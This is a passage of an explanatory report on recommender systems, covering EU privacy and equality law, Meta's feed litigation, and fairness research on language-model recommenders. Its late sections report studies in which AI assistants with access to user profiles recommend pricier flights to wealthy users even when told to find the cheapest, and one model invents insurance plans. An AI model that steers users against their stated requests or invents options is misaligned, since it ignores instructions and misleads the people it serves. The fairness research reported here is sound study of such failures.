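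The evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them gender-neutral wording and pictures, and paid Facebook to run them. After about a week, adverts for mechanics and electricians had gone mostly to men, and adverts for teachers and hairdressers mostly to women. Tests in the Netherlands and France gave similar results. Like a paired test, comparing different jobs helps rule out the mix of Facebook users as the cause, since a surplus of men can't explain why the hairdressing advert went mostly to women.

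According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to decide who sees which advert. Since 2021, Meta had required people advertising jobs in Europe to declare that their adverts were for jobs and to accept narrower targeting options. This restricted advertisers' use of gender, but Meta's own algorithm continued to use it. Meta's main defence was that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

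The Institute found that Meta had failed in its duty of care towards Dutch users. It did not find discrimination by age, although Bannor says that some age groups saw more of the adverts than others in the tests. She calls the ruling the first in Europe to hold a big technology company to account under a country's equal treatment law. Its practical force is limited because the Institute's rulings are not legally binding.

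In late 2025, France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also found Meta's algorithms unlawfully discriminatory and gave the company three months to fix the problem. Removing gender from the delivery models might not be enough. Meta says it has already tried to do that in the United States, and adverts there still reached skewed audiences until the company corrected the bids. A similar correction in Europe would have to measure who sees each advert. This is fairly easy for gender, which most users state, but measuring ethnicity would run into the EU's strict rules on using sensitive data to test for bias.

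## The European right to a feed without profiling

European law tries to give users a choice, whereas Meta's American settlement changed who saw housing adverts without giving those people any say. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, governs online platforms. Together they give users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that does not depend on a profile of them. A Dutch court ruled in 2025 that Meta had made this right too hard to use.

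### Consent and its alternatives

A platform needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it can profile anyone. The best known is consent. A platform can also rely on its "legitimate interests", meaning its own business reasons, as long as the user's interests don't outweigh them. It then doesn't have to ask for consent, and the user can only object afterwards.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on how the two laws apply together. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, according to the EDPB (2025). If a company relies on legitimate interests, people have an unconditional right to stop it using their data for direct marketing, including targeted adverts. The right to object is weaker for an ordinary feed, because the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue.

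Collaborative filtering counts as profiling because it analyses behaviour to predict what someone will like, but a list of bestsellers doesn't, because every visitor sees the same one. The popularity-based homepage that Alibaba tested would therefore not count as profiling either, so a platform can comply with the law and still offer a very poor alternative.

### Guesses about religion, health and politics

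The GDPR bans the use of some kinds of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban covers data on ethnic origin, political opinions, religious and philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the ban also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put declarations of interests online, where the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation.

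Citing a 2023 ruling in a case involving Meta, the EDPB adds that it makes no difference whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company meant to find it out. If a shop's software wrongly infers from food purchases that a customer is Muslim, the inference is still sensitive data. Without this rule, a company could cite its software's error rate as a defence.

Gender and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so the guesses about gender that researchers made from film and music histories would not count as sensitive. Equality law still protects people against discrimination on both grounds. The political views that Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred from a Netflix subscriber's ratings would clearly count as sensitive data.

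It is much less clear how strong a clue has to be. A recommender's embeddings may reflect users' religion even if nobody recorded it. Under a strict reading, almost any service with long user histories would need explicit consent, while a loose reading would let a company avoid the rule by never naming the trait its software had picked up. One respondent to the EDPB's consultation argued that the strict reading could hinder the removal of harmful content, which also involves handling sensitive data incidentally.

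The rules are stricter for adverts than for other recommendations. Article 26 of the DSA bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with sensitive data, even if the user has consented. No such ban applies to unpaid suggestions. With a user's explicit consent, a platform could use her inferred religion to suggest a church choir, but not to show her the choir's advert.

### What platforms must explain and offer

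Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain their main ranking criteria in their terms of service, in language that users can easily understand. If platforms offer several ways of ordering a list, they must let users change their choice at any time, directly from where the list appears.

Suppose the neighbourhood site explains that it suggests groups liked by people with similar ratings. Carla would learn why she keeps seeing the repair café, but not that the method works badly for people with unusual tastes. Article 27 does not require a platform to publish how good its recommendations are for different groups of users.

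Article 38 applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option that does not use profiling. The article doesn't specify what this option should be, so a platform could show the newest or the most popular posts first. As Trattner points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (2026), neither article gives users a general right to reset their profile.

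Article 38 covers each recommender system, so it seems to include friend and group suggestions as well as the main feed. But it would do little for people like Leila, the sex worker whose clients appeared among her suggestions. An option without profiling changes what its user sees, but the platform can still suggest that user to other people.

### The guidelines of September 2026

The EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. Under the guidelines, very large platforms should present profiled and non-profiled options equally, avoid nudging users towards the profiled one, and honour users' choices. While a user has the non-profiled option on, the platform should not keep collecting and processing personal data to profile them.

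The halt to profiling is the part of this right that matters most for privacy. Without it, someone who chose a chronological feed would see posts in a different order while the company kept recording everything she looked at. The EDPB's draft ruled out even profiling "to be prepared" for a user who might switch back. If a person changed feeds several times a day, the company would have to stop profiling her each time she used the non-profiled feed.

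The final version is narrower in one respect. According to the EDPB's report on its consultation, the text now specifies that platforms should not profile these users for recommendations. That seems to let platforms profile the same people for adverts if they have a legal basis. A user who turns profiling off could then still see adverts based on profiling, which is probably not what most people would expect.

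The draft also included a rule that a platform may use profiling only after the user has chosen it. This would replace the right to opt out with an opt-in system, a far bigger change for companies than adjusting a page's layout. The summary of the final version calls for equal presentation but does not mention that rule.

In the guidelines, the EDPB also says it cannot rule out that showing someone particular content is a "decision" covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where the consequences can be serious. Its draft of the guidelines gave recommenders for housing and jobs as examples. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, people can usually ask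 for human intervention and challenge the result.

The right to challenge a decision could help people who get worse housing or job suggestions, but it is hard for them to use. Someone who never saw an advert for a flat doesn't know there is anything to challenge, unlike a loan applicant whom a bank has turned down.

### Objections to the guidelines

Of the 33 responses to the consultation, 18 came from companies and business associations and five from non-governmental organisations. Businesses wanted more recognition of the benefits of profiling and argued that a restrictive reading of the GDPR would threaten innovation in choosing content. Civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2025), a network of campaign groups, hoped that having to comply with both laws would also push platforms away from adverts that rely on profiling.

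Meta objected that neither law requires platforms to stop profiling while the non-profiled option is on, or to present the two options equally. It also argued that the board had wrongly applied Article 22 to the ordinary operation of recommender systems.

Meta is right that Article 38 contains no such duties, since it only requires that an option exist. But the board also relies on the GDPR, which requires data minimisation and privacy-protective design. If a user has refused profiled recommendations, it is hard to see why the company needs to keep building a profile for that purpose. The case for equal presentation is weaker, because it depends on how far the general duty of privacy-protective design reaches. The two sides are closer on Article 22 than Meta's complaint suggests, since the board limits its warning to recommendations with serious consequences, and few people would say that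 recommending an ordinary entertainment video has them.

Companies can use the guidelines to see how regulators are likely to interpret the law, but they are not binding, and a court may disagree. Dutch judges had decided some of the same questions before the board adopted the guidelines.

### *Bits of Freedom v Meta*

In September 2025, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta's Irish subsidiary over the non-profiled feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The group asked for a fast preliminary ruling because the Netherlands would elect a new parliament on 29 October.

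Both apps had a non-profiled feed, but EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* describes it as hidden behind a logo. Users who chose it lost direct access to some features, including their private messages. The profiled feed also came back whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on 2 October that Meta was breaking Articles 27 and 38. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that users must deliberately select the non-profiled feed, so moving to another section cannot plausibly count as a decision to give it up. The court also reasoned that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and undermines users' autonomy. It connected this to the freedom to gather information, which is especially important before an election.

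The judge gave Meta two weeks to make two changes. It had to keep a user's choice in place when the user changed sections or closed and reopened the app. It also had to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on Facebook's homepage, on Instagram's Android homepage and in the Reels video sections of both services. The court's model was Meta's own comment sections, where users could switch between "For you" and "Latest" with a tap. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law.

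A Meta spokesperson told AFP, in a report carried by SpaceDaily, that the company fundamentally disagreed and had already made substantial changes to meet its obligations. In court, Meta had argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri reads these arguments together as a sign that the company did not intend to comply. That may be too harsh, because one argument is about urgency and the other about engineering. But if the court had accepted both, the order would have lapsed before Meta had to change anything.

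On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the orders until the end of the year, so the election that had made the case urgent took place under the old design. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026. This took just over three months, about half its shortest estimate, although around 4% of users were to keep the old version until mid-March while Meta looked for bugs.

In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old limit of €5 million in 50 days and then faced no further penalty for delay.

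Bits of Freedom lost on other points. It argued that a small "v" next to "For You" was too obscure a way to reach the non-profiled feed in Instagram's iPhone app, but the judges said people commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. They also declined to consider the features users lose in the non-profiled feed, because the group had not attached a legal claim to this complaint. A platform may therefore still be able to discourage people from using the option by making it less convenient.

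The appeal also did not settle whether Meta had broken the DSA. Before the hearing, the company withdrew its challenge to that finding and said it would contest it in full proceedings instead. Meta maintains that the European Commission and European regulators should decide such questions, not national courts. Fabbri finds this legally unsound, since people can enforce the DSA through national courts, but notes that the Commission had not officially interpreted what Article 27 requires of these menus.

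### Whether people can use the choice

The case was about a choice that Meta had made difficult. It doesn't show how many people would leave the profiled feed if that were easy, or how many accept profiling because they see no alternative.

The University of Southampton's *Users engage with online health platforms despite privacy concerns* (2026) gives some evidence of the second attitude. In 2023, researchers interviewed 22 British adults about websites, AI and online health services. Eight had experience of a mental health condition. Twelve of the 22 said they generally distrusted the internet, but they kept using it and accepted cookie settings they were uncomfortable with. Some felt they had little choice, because refusing cookies would shut them out of most services. One said cookies were designed to "wear you down". The researchers call this attitude digital resignation.

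The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they trusted these services. The researchers were a little surprised, since they had expected that people with serious mental health conditions might be more suspicious.

Interviews with 22 people can't show how common this resignation is, and these dealt with cookies and health sites, not feeds. Some participants also accepted for convenience, which is a good reason to consent. But the study does show why a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that people are content with the terms, since people who have given up also click "accept".

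Figures on how many people choose a feed without profiling would be more useful, but the Commission was still trying to get them in 2025. Fabbri reports that the Commission advertised a research contract that August to find out, among other things, how often users switch to such a feed.

Such figures need careful reading because the design of the menu affects them. Suppose 1,000 people want a chronological feed, open the app ten times a day and have to select the feed each time. If 2% of those still selecting it give up each time they open the app, only about 240 are left after a week. Someone counting them then would be likely to conclude that about three-quarters of the 1,000 preferred the profiled feed.

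The Dutch case makes it possible to measure this. Since January 2026, users in the Netherlands have been able to make a lasting choice of feed, so the Commission could ask Meta how many of them use the non-profiled one and compare that number with earlier figures and with other countries. Comparing them with the 4% of users who were to keep the old version until March could be even more informative. If Meta picked that 4% at random, the comparison would be close to an experiment on whether a visible, lasting option changes what people do.

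Privacy rules make it slightly harder to count how many people turn profiling off. In its draft, the EDPB told platforms not to keep a history of a user's previous choices. This is sensible, since a record of when someone turned profiling off could be revealing. A platform can still publish daily totals, but without individual histories it can't easily distinguish a thousand people who switched once from a hundred who switched ten times.

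### Controls that adjust the profile

Some users want their feed to use only part of their profile. Trattner gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. A feed without profiling would stop this, but the person would also lose everything they liked about the old recommendations.

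On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. A language model interprets the request, and the feed can change within the same session. This is easier than searching through menus, and users can ask for something as specific as local news without disaster videos.

The request is not binding, though. Meta combines it with the signals it already has, so Trattner asks what happens when a request conflicts with what the user does later. If the person with the healthy friend asks for no more posts about the illness and then reads one article, the software might treat this as renewed interest. Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, and that platforms should explain what they will show instead. TikTok's topic controls are similarly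 limited, as the company says they don't remove a subject entirely.

Controls of this kind also give the company more personal data. Two weeks of clicks on articles about cancer could have many explanations, but a written request to see fewer posts about chemotherapy is much clearer. If the request concerns the user's own treatment, it is health data under the GDPR. On Threads, another Meta service, people can make such requests in public posts, where others can read them too.

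Meta's August 2026 settlement in the United States includes a chronological feed, but its restrictions mainly aim to curb the use of Facebook and Instagram by under-18s. *Meta settles landmark lawsuit for $18B* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company agreed to pay more than $18 billion to end a case brought by 29 state attorneys general. They had accused it of deliberately designing addictive systems.

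A chronological feed can make an app less compelling without making it more private, because the company can still record how long someone looks at each post. Under the EDPB's guidelines, however, when a user chooses the non-profiled option, the platform should not profile them for recommendations. Article 38 covers every very large platform and users of any age, while the settlement binds one company.

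European regulators are also concerned about compulsive use. In July 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations that keep people scrolling. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, but they are voluntary.

These controls do little for people who never open the settings, so the default matters more than the number of options. The new Facebook controls seem most useful for people who like a personalised feed but want to correct it. They are no substitute for Article 38, because users who write instructions still have a profile.

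### Sensitive data for testing bias

A platform needs data on its users' ethnicity to check whether its recommendations treat ethnic groups equally, but the GDPR normally bans it from using such data. Estimating ethnicity from names and postcodes, as Meta does in the United States, would not avoid the ban, because an inferred trait counts as sensitive even when the inference is wrong.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, made a limited exception that allowed providers of "high-risk" AI systems to use sensitive data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those that target job adverts or filter job applications, but not normally film or music recommenders. *It's complicated* (2025) uses the exception as an example of the Act giving developers rights as well as burdens.

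The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It replaces Article 10(5) with a wider exception in a new Article 4a. The exception now covers organisations that use high-risk systems as well as those that supply them, and also the providers and users of other AI systems. A music service can now rely on it to test its recommendations if possible biases are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Worse flat or job suggestions for one ethnic group would very probably meet that standard, though worse playlists may not.

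The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit any reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
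- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

Some methods that American companies use would be hard to reconcile with these conditions. Airbnb has an outside partner record guests' perceived race, which may conflict with the rule against access by other parties if the partner counts as one. Meta's American system corrects the audience of each advert as it runs. Because the next advert may also be skewed, the bias is never permanently corrected, and it isn't obvious when Meta would have to delete the data.

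Companies also can't use the data for anything else. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) considers an employer that collects applicants' ethnic origin to correct a bias in recruitment. That can be lawful, but using the same data for another purpose breaks both the AI Act and the GDPR. The paper discusses the old exception, but Article 4a has the same restriction.

Privacy regulators themselves supported a wider exception. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted that using sensitive data creates extra risks for the people it describes. But they argued that undetected bias may harm many more people once a system is in use, and that no list of high-risk systems can cover everything that might do harm. They still wanted the exception to be narrow,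 and objected to the Commission's proposal to weaken the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The final law keeps the "strictly necessary" test.

It also states that the wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias. A company that suspects its recommendations are unfair can therefore choose not to test them. But under a general duty to test, every small forum and music service might have to start collecting data on its users' ethnicity and religion. It makes more sense to require tests only where a bad recommendation can deprive someone of a home or a job.

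The AI Act will require bias checks on systems that recommend job adverts, but the amendment postponed the duties on these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly. As of December 2026, companies are allowed to use sensitive data for these checks.

### Should the right to switch off go further?

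Those who want a stronger right argue that it would protect users' autonomy. People get much of their news from feeds, and a company that earns money from profiled adverts has an interest in keeping them on the profiled feed. Meta's conduct before the Dutch ruling supports this argument, since a setting that does not save users' choices has no obvious benefit to them.

Defenders of profiling can reply that most people get a worse service without it, and that small sellers may suffer too, as they did on Alibaba's homepage. This is a good argument against banning profiled feeds, but Article 38 doesn't ban them. It is a much weaker argument against a visible button to turn profiling off, because most people will keep profiled feeds if they are as valuable to users as platforms believe.

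Opting out can also affect others. If the few people who share Carla's tastes switch profiling off, her recommendations get worse even though she has changed nothing. That is a real loss to her, but it doesn't give her a claim on their data. A service could ask those people whether they are willing to share it.

A separate part of the proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. The Commission originally proposed new wording for Article 22 and for the definition of personal data, but a draft compromise among national governments appeared to drop both changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). On 1 July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that the proposal still had to go through the legislative process. The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act that may cover unfair personalisation.

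Meta has taken the Bits of Freedom case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The court will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but it won't re-examine the facts. The appeal was still pending in late July. Fabbri thinks a win for Bits of Freedom could influence how courts elsewhere in the EU read Articles 27 and 38. If Meta wins, Dutch users may go back to the version of the feed that the rest of the EU has.

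## Recommendations by language models and personal assistants

Facebook's newest controls use a language model to interpret what people ask for, but a language model can also choose the recommendations itself. Language models are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, a June survey by Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes how they can work out a person's tastes from reviews, reorder another system's list, write a whole list or explain one.

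Collaborative filtering needs clicks or ratings, so it works poorly for new users and rarely suggests new clubs. A language model can start from a single sentence because it has learned from its training text what choirs and chess clubs are like. But that text also associates certain kinds of people with certain activities. Ma and colleagues warn that these associations can push recommendations towards the dominant culture and away from local or niche options, even when users say nothing about who they are.

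### What one request can reveal

Suppose a new resident writes to the neighbourhood site's assistant: "It's Agnieszka. Is there a wee club I could join? Evenings are fine now the grandkids have gone home, but not Monday, Wednesday or Friday, as I'm worn out after the clinic."

She has asked for a club and said when she is free. Her name also suggests Polish origins, "wee" suggests Scotland or Northern Ireland, and the grandchildren suggest that she is over 50. Three tiring clinic days a week would fit kidney dialysis. Any of these guesses could be wrong, and she may just work at the clinic. A language model can make such guesses from one message, whereas an ordinary recommender would need many clicks and usually other people's labelled records.

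Deleting the gender or age fields doesn't prevent this. Ma and colleagues report that models can still infer such traits from what people write. An assistant that remembers conversations could also use the remark about the clinic months later, when Agnieszka asks about travel insurance. That would violate Agnieszka's privacy on Nissenbaum's view, even if the guess was right, because she mentioned the clinic only to explain which evenings suited her.

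### The counterfactual test

Researchers mostly test these systems for unfairness by changing one fact about the user and checking whether the recommendations change. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) gives the underlying definition, under which a recommender is counterfactually fair to a person if it would recommend the same things had that person belonged to any other demographic group.

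To run the test, a researcher sends a request without the trait, sends it again with the trait stated or implied, and measures how far the two lists overlap. Suppose the assistant first suggests the running club, choir, chess club, community garden and repair café. When the request adds "I'm 72", it suggests the choir, chess club, community garden, bowls club and history society. The Jaccard score, which also compares people's contacts in friend suggestion, divides the shared items by all the different items on either list:

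overlap = 3 / (5 + 5 − 3) = 3/7, or about 0.43

Many chatbots give different answers to the same question, so a low score doesn't prove that age caused the change. If two identical requests share four clubs out of five, their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. Only the further drop to 0.43 can be due to the remark about age. Ma and colleagues criticise many studies for reporting a single run, which leaves it unclear how stable the gaps in those studies are.

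### ChatGPT in 2023

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced FaiRLLM, the first benchmark of this kind, in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* They told ChatGPT that the user was a fan of a particular singer or film director and asked for 20 titles. They then repeated the request with a user trait added, such as "African" or "female". They tested 500 singers, 500 directors and eight traits, with ChatGPT's randomness set to the minimum.

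The researchers averaged each group's overlap with the list for a user who had stated no trait. Their main measure of unfairness was the difference between the highest and lowest group averages. For films, the average overlap ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 between racial groups, a gap of 0.17, so the closest group shared roughly 13 of 20 films with the neutral list and the furthest shared about 10. The gap was 0.19 between countries and 0.09 between genders. In music, the largest gap was 0.06, between religions, or less than one song in 20.

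The neutral list is what people get if they keep their race or religion private. When it resembles one group's list more than another's, some groups may lose more than others by staying private. But the measure can miss large differences between groups. If the lists for women and men each have an overlap of 0.5 with the neutral list, the gap is zero, even if women and men get quite different films.

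### Tests on newer models

*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, 2026) applies a similar test to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and reports a gap of 0.14 between the most and least favoured groups. As with ChatGPT, the disparities persisted when requests contained typing errors or were in other languages.

In August 2026, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues published *Fair on the Surface?*, a study of six models that anyone can download. They gave each model up to 20 items from a user's history, then changed only one sentence about the user, such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". The table shows how much the film recommendations changed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Changes near the top of a list count for more.

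| Model | Gender changed | Age changed | Race changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Dolphin-34B | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

These are large changes for one sentence, and Mistral-7B replaced almost its whole list when the user's race changed. It would help to know how much the lists change after an irrelevant sentence, such as one about the colour of the user's bicycle. Lu and colleagues also checked how many recommendations matched the genres in a user's history. With Mistral-7B, changing the user's race changed this share by an average of 0.31 for books, or about three books in ten. The measure doesn't record whether the share rose or fell, so it can't show which group got worse matches.

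They also compared the numbers inside each model as it processed the two versions. For some users, these changed a lot while the list stayed much the same. That is hard to call unfair in itself, since the user gets nearly the same recommendations, but a differently worded request might lead to different ones. Suppressing the gender signal inside Qwen-32B cut the internal difference to about an eighth, yet the change in its film lists more than doubled, from 0.36 to 0.76. This may be because the intervention made the model's recommendations less stable in general. Either way, a developer who removes a trait from a model's internals still has to check the lists.

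### Dearer flights for richer users

Personal assistants can have access to far more information about a user than one sentence provides. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as assistants that could look up a user's profile or read the user's email. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each user made the same requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the assistant recommended five options from a fixed list of 200.

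The table shows how much more the average recommendation cost for wealthy users than for poor ones when the assistant could look up the user's full profile. The researchers left out Gemini 3 Flash's insurance result because the model invented plans too often.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $145 | – |
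| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

On average, the flights the models recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended by an assistant that knew nothing about the user, and the flights they recommended to poor users cost $51 less. This isn't necessarily bad for either group. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a wealthy traveller may well want a better seat.

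Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users is much harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Giving a maximum price reduced the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" flight did, and nearly closed it for most of the capable models.

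Limiting the assistant's data helped only if it removed the right data. Blocking the financial part of the profile almost eliminated the gap in flight prices, but blocking the user's job raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two emails, its flight gap was $248, compared with $59 when it could read the whole inbox. A suspected reason is that models with little access go straight to the financial emails, which would have less influence if the models also read other messages. A rule that limits only the amount of data could therefore make the steering worse.

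### Personalisation or stereotype

*CFaiRLLM* (2024) objects that FaiRLLM's method can count a list of recommendations as unfair simply because it changes in response to what the user said. Someone who writes "as a woman interested in films" may want the answer to reflect that. *CFaiRLLM* proposes comparing the list with the user's true preferences and counting a change against the system only if it makes the recommendations worse for that user. This is a better test, but it requires knowing those preferences.

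The case for using a trait also depends on what other information the model has about the user. Zhang and colleagues gave the model one favourite singer, so age or country might have helped it predict the person's taste. In Lu and colleagues' test, the model had up to 20 films, books or games that the user had chosen. Gender should add little to that, so a large change in the recommendations looks more like stereotyping.

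There is some direct evidence that stereotypes make recommendations less accurate. *FAIDER* (2026) describes a method that discourages a model from basing its choices on the user's sensitive traits. It reduced differences between the lists by 20–45% compared with an earlier method. In some tests, the model also found slightly more of the items users had liked than it did without the method, which suggests that it had been picking stereotypical items instead. But on the MovieLens films it found fewer, so removing the influence of a trait can also make recommendations less accurate.

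A simpler remedy is to tell the model to be fair. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tests this in high-stakes areas such as job recommendation, where people rarely state their gender but may reveal it through a pronoun or a social role. The instructions improved fairness by up to 74%, but the model sometimes over-adjusted. For instance, it might fill a woman's list with engineering jobs to avoid a stereotype, even though nothing in her history suggested engineering.

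When recommending a club to Agnieszka, a sensible assistant would consider which evenings she is free and ask about anything else it needs to know. It could ask every user whether they want a club with step-free access. That would help her if her health is poor, and the assistant wouldn't have to guess whether it is.

### Which privacy protections weaken the signal

In their survey, Ma and colleagues write that differential privacy, federated learning and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes or invented names) can reduce leaks but may also make recommendations less personal. They say this loss may be greatest for underrepresented users, people with niche tastes and little-known items, because the system already has so little data on them.

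The survey relies on Parsarad and Wagner for the uneven effects of privacy protection, but neither they nor Müllner and colleagues tested language models. The evidence shows that people with unusual tastes lose out when older kinds of recommender protect privacy, but it does not yet show this for users of language models.

Noise in local fans' records might matter less when a language model makes the recommendations, because a model trained on text about early music doesn't need many of those records to recommend an early-music group. But a model with a weak signal about a person may default to the mainstream tastes that dominate its training text.

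Pseudonymisation probably has the smallest drawbacks of the three for most people. Agnieszka's request would work just as well without her name, and she could replace the remark about the clinic with "free on Tuesday and Thursday evenings". But someone who wants a choir that can accommodate an oxygen cylinder can't leave out that revealing detail, because the recommendation depends on it.

### An agent that shares only what a request needs

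Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that each person have an agent that holds their data and deals with outside services for them. In their example, someone wants a quiet vegetarian dinner in Tokyo after nine. The agent asks a booking platform only about free tables, a local friend only about the atmosphere and a vegetarian community only about the food. It records what it told each of them, and the user can inspect the record and change the rules for next time.

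The agent has to weigh what it gains by asking against what it gives away:

value = expected usefulness − (*a* × cost + *b* × privacy loss + *c* × delay + *d* × risk of bad information)

The weights *a* to *d* represent how much the user cares about each drawback. Suppose telling a sports centre about Agnieszka's clinic visits would raise the expected usefulness of its answer by 0.02, with a privacy loss of 0.5. If *b* is 0.1, the weighted privacy loss is 0.05, which is more than the gain of 0.02, so the agent should not mention the visits.

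The team tested part of the idea on 200 deliberately difficult restaurant requests based on Yelp data. Each request had ten candidates. One was the right answer, and others were decoys, highly rated restaurants that broke one of the user's conditions. A ranking based on the platform's own data, without a language model, put the right restaurant in the top three 23% of the time. Picking three at random would have included it 30% of the time, so the decoys were pushing the right restaurant down the ranking.

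In the other versions, GPT-5.4 ranked the candidates using either the platform's data alone or evidence from several simulated sources. The agent gave these sources either all the information it had or only what they needed. The exposure score adds up the personal details disclosed, with more weight on sensitive ones.

| Evidence | Details shared | Right restaurant in top three | Exposure score |
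|---|---|---|---|
| Platform only | – | 67.5% | – |
| All five sources | Everything | 69.0% | 68.2 |
| Three chosen sources | Everything | 71.5% | 37.7 |
| All five sources | Only what was needed | 70.5% | 14.9 |
| Three chosen sources | Only what was needed | 74.0% | 8.8 |

Asking fewer sources and sharing less with them cut exposure by 87% compared with sharing everything with all five, and accuracy did not fall. It rose from 69% to 74%, but that is a difference of ten restaurants out of 200, and the researchers warn against relying on such small differences without further tests.

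The fall in exposure was largely a result of the experiment's design, since the researchers wrote the disclosure rules and set the weights by hand. They also didn't calculate an exposure score for the platform-only version, so the test can't show that a personal agent reveals less than an ordinary recommender. Real sources would also be harder to deal with, since a restaurant could refuse to answer without more details or word its description to mislead the agent.

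### The provider as the new holder of the profile

Controlled disclosure protects Agnieszka from the sports centre, but not from the company that runs her agent. To decide what to withhold, the agent needs information about her health, contacts and calendar, which together make a fuller profile than any one shop or social network would normally have. Yuan, He and colleagues acknowledge that a platform or model supplier may still host the agent or influence it financially. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists this concentration of personal information as a risk, according to SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI*.

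*6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports research by the Spanish institute IMDEA, which also found that rejecting cookies left about 81% of third-party services active. If a chatbot named Agnieszka's conversation "Evening clubs for dialysis patients", the title alone would reveal her probable diagnosis to a tracker.

One option is to run the agent on the user's own device. The ICO suggests that such an agent could compare several contract offers and choose one without giving the companies any personal information. This would address the provider's access to the user's information, but not how the agent uses that information. Priyanshu and colleagues ran the three Qwen models on their own machines instead of through a company's service, and two still recommended wealthy users flights that cost about $140 more. The smallest model showed almost no price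 gap, but it looked up the financial information in only 30% of trials.

Yuan, He and colleagues want people to be able to inspect their agent's rules, withdraw them and take them to another provider. Being able to take the rules elsewhere may matter most, because someone who has spent years teaching an agent their preferences would otherwise find it hard to switch.

### The UK regulator on conversational advertising

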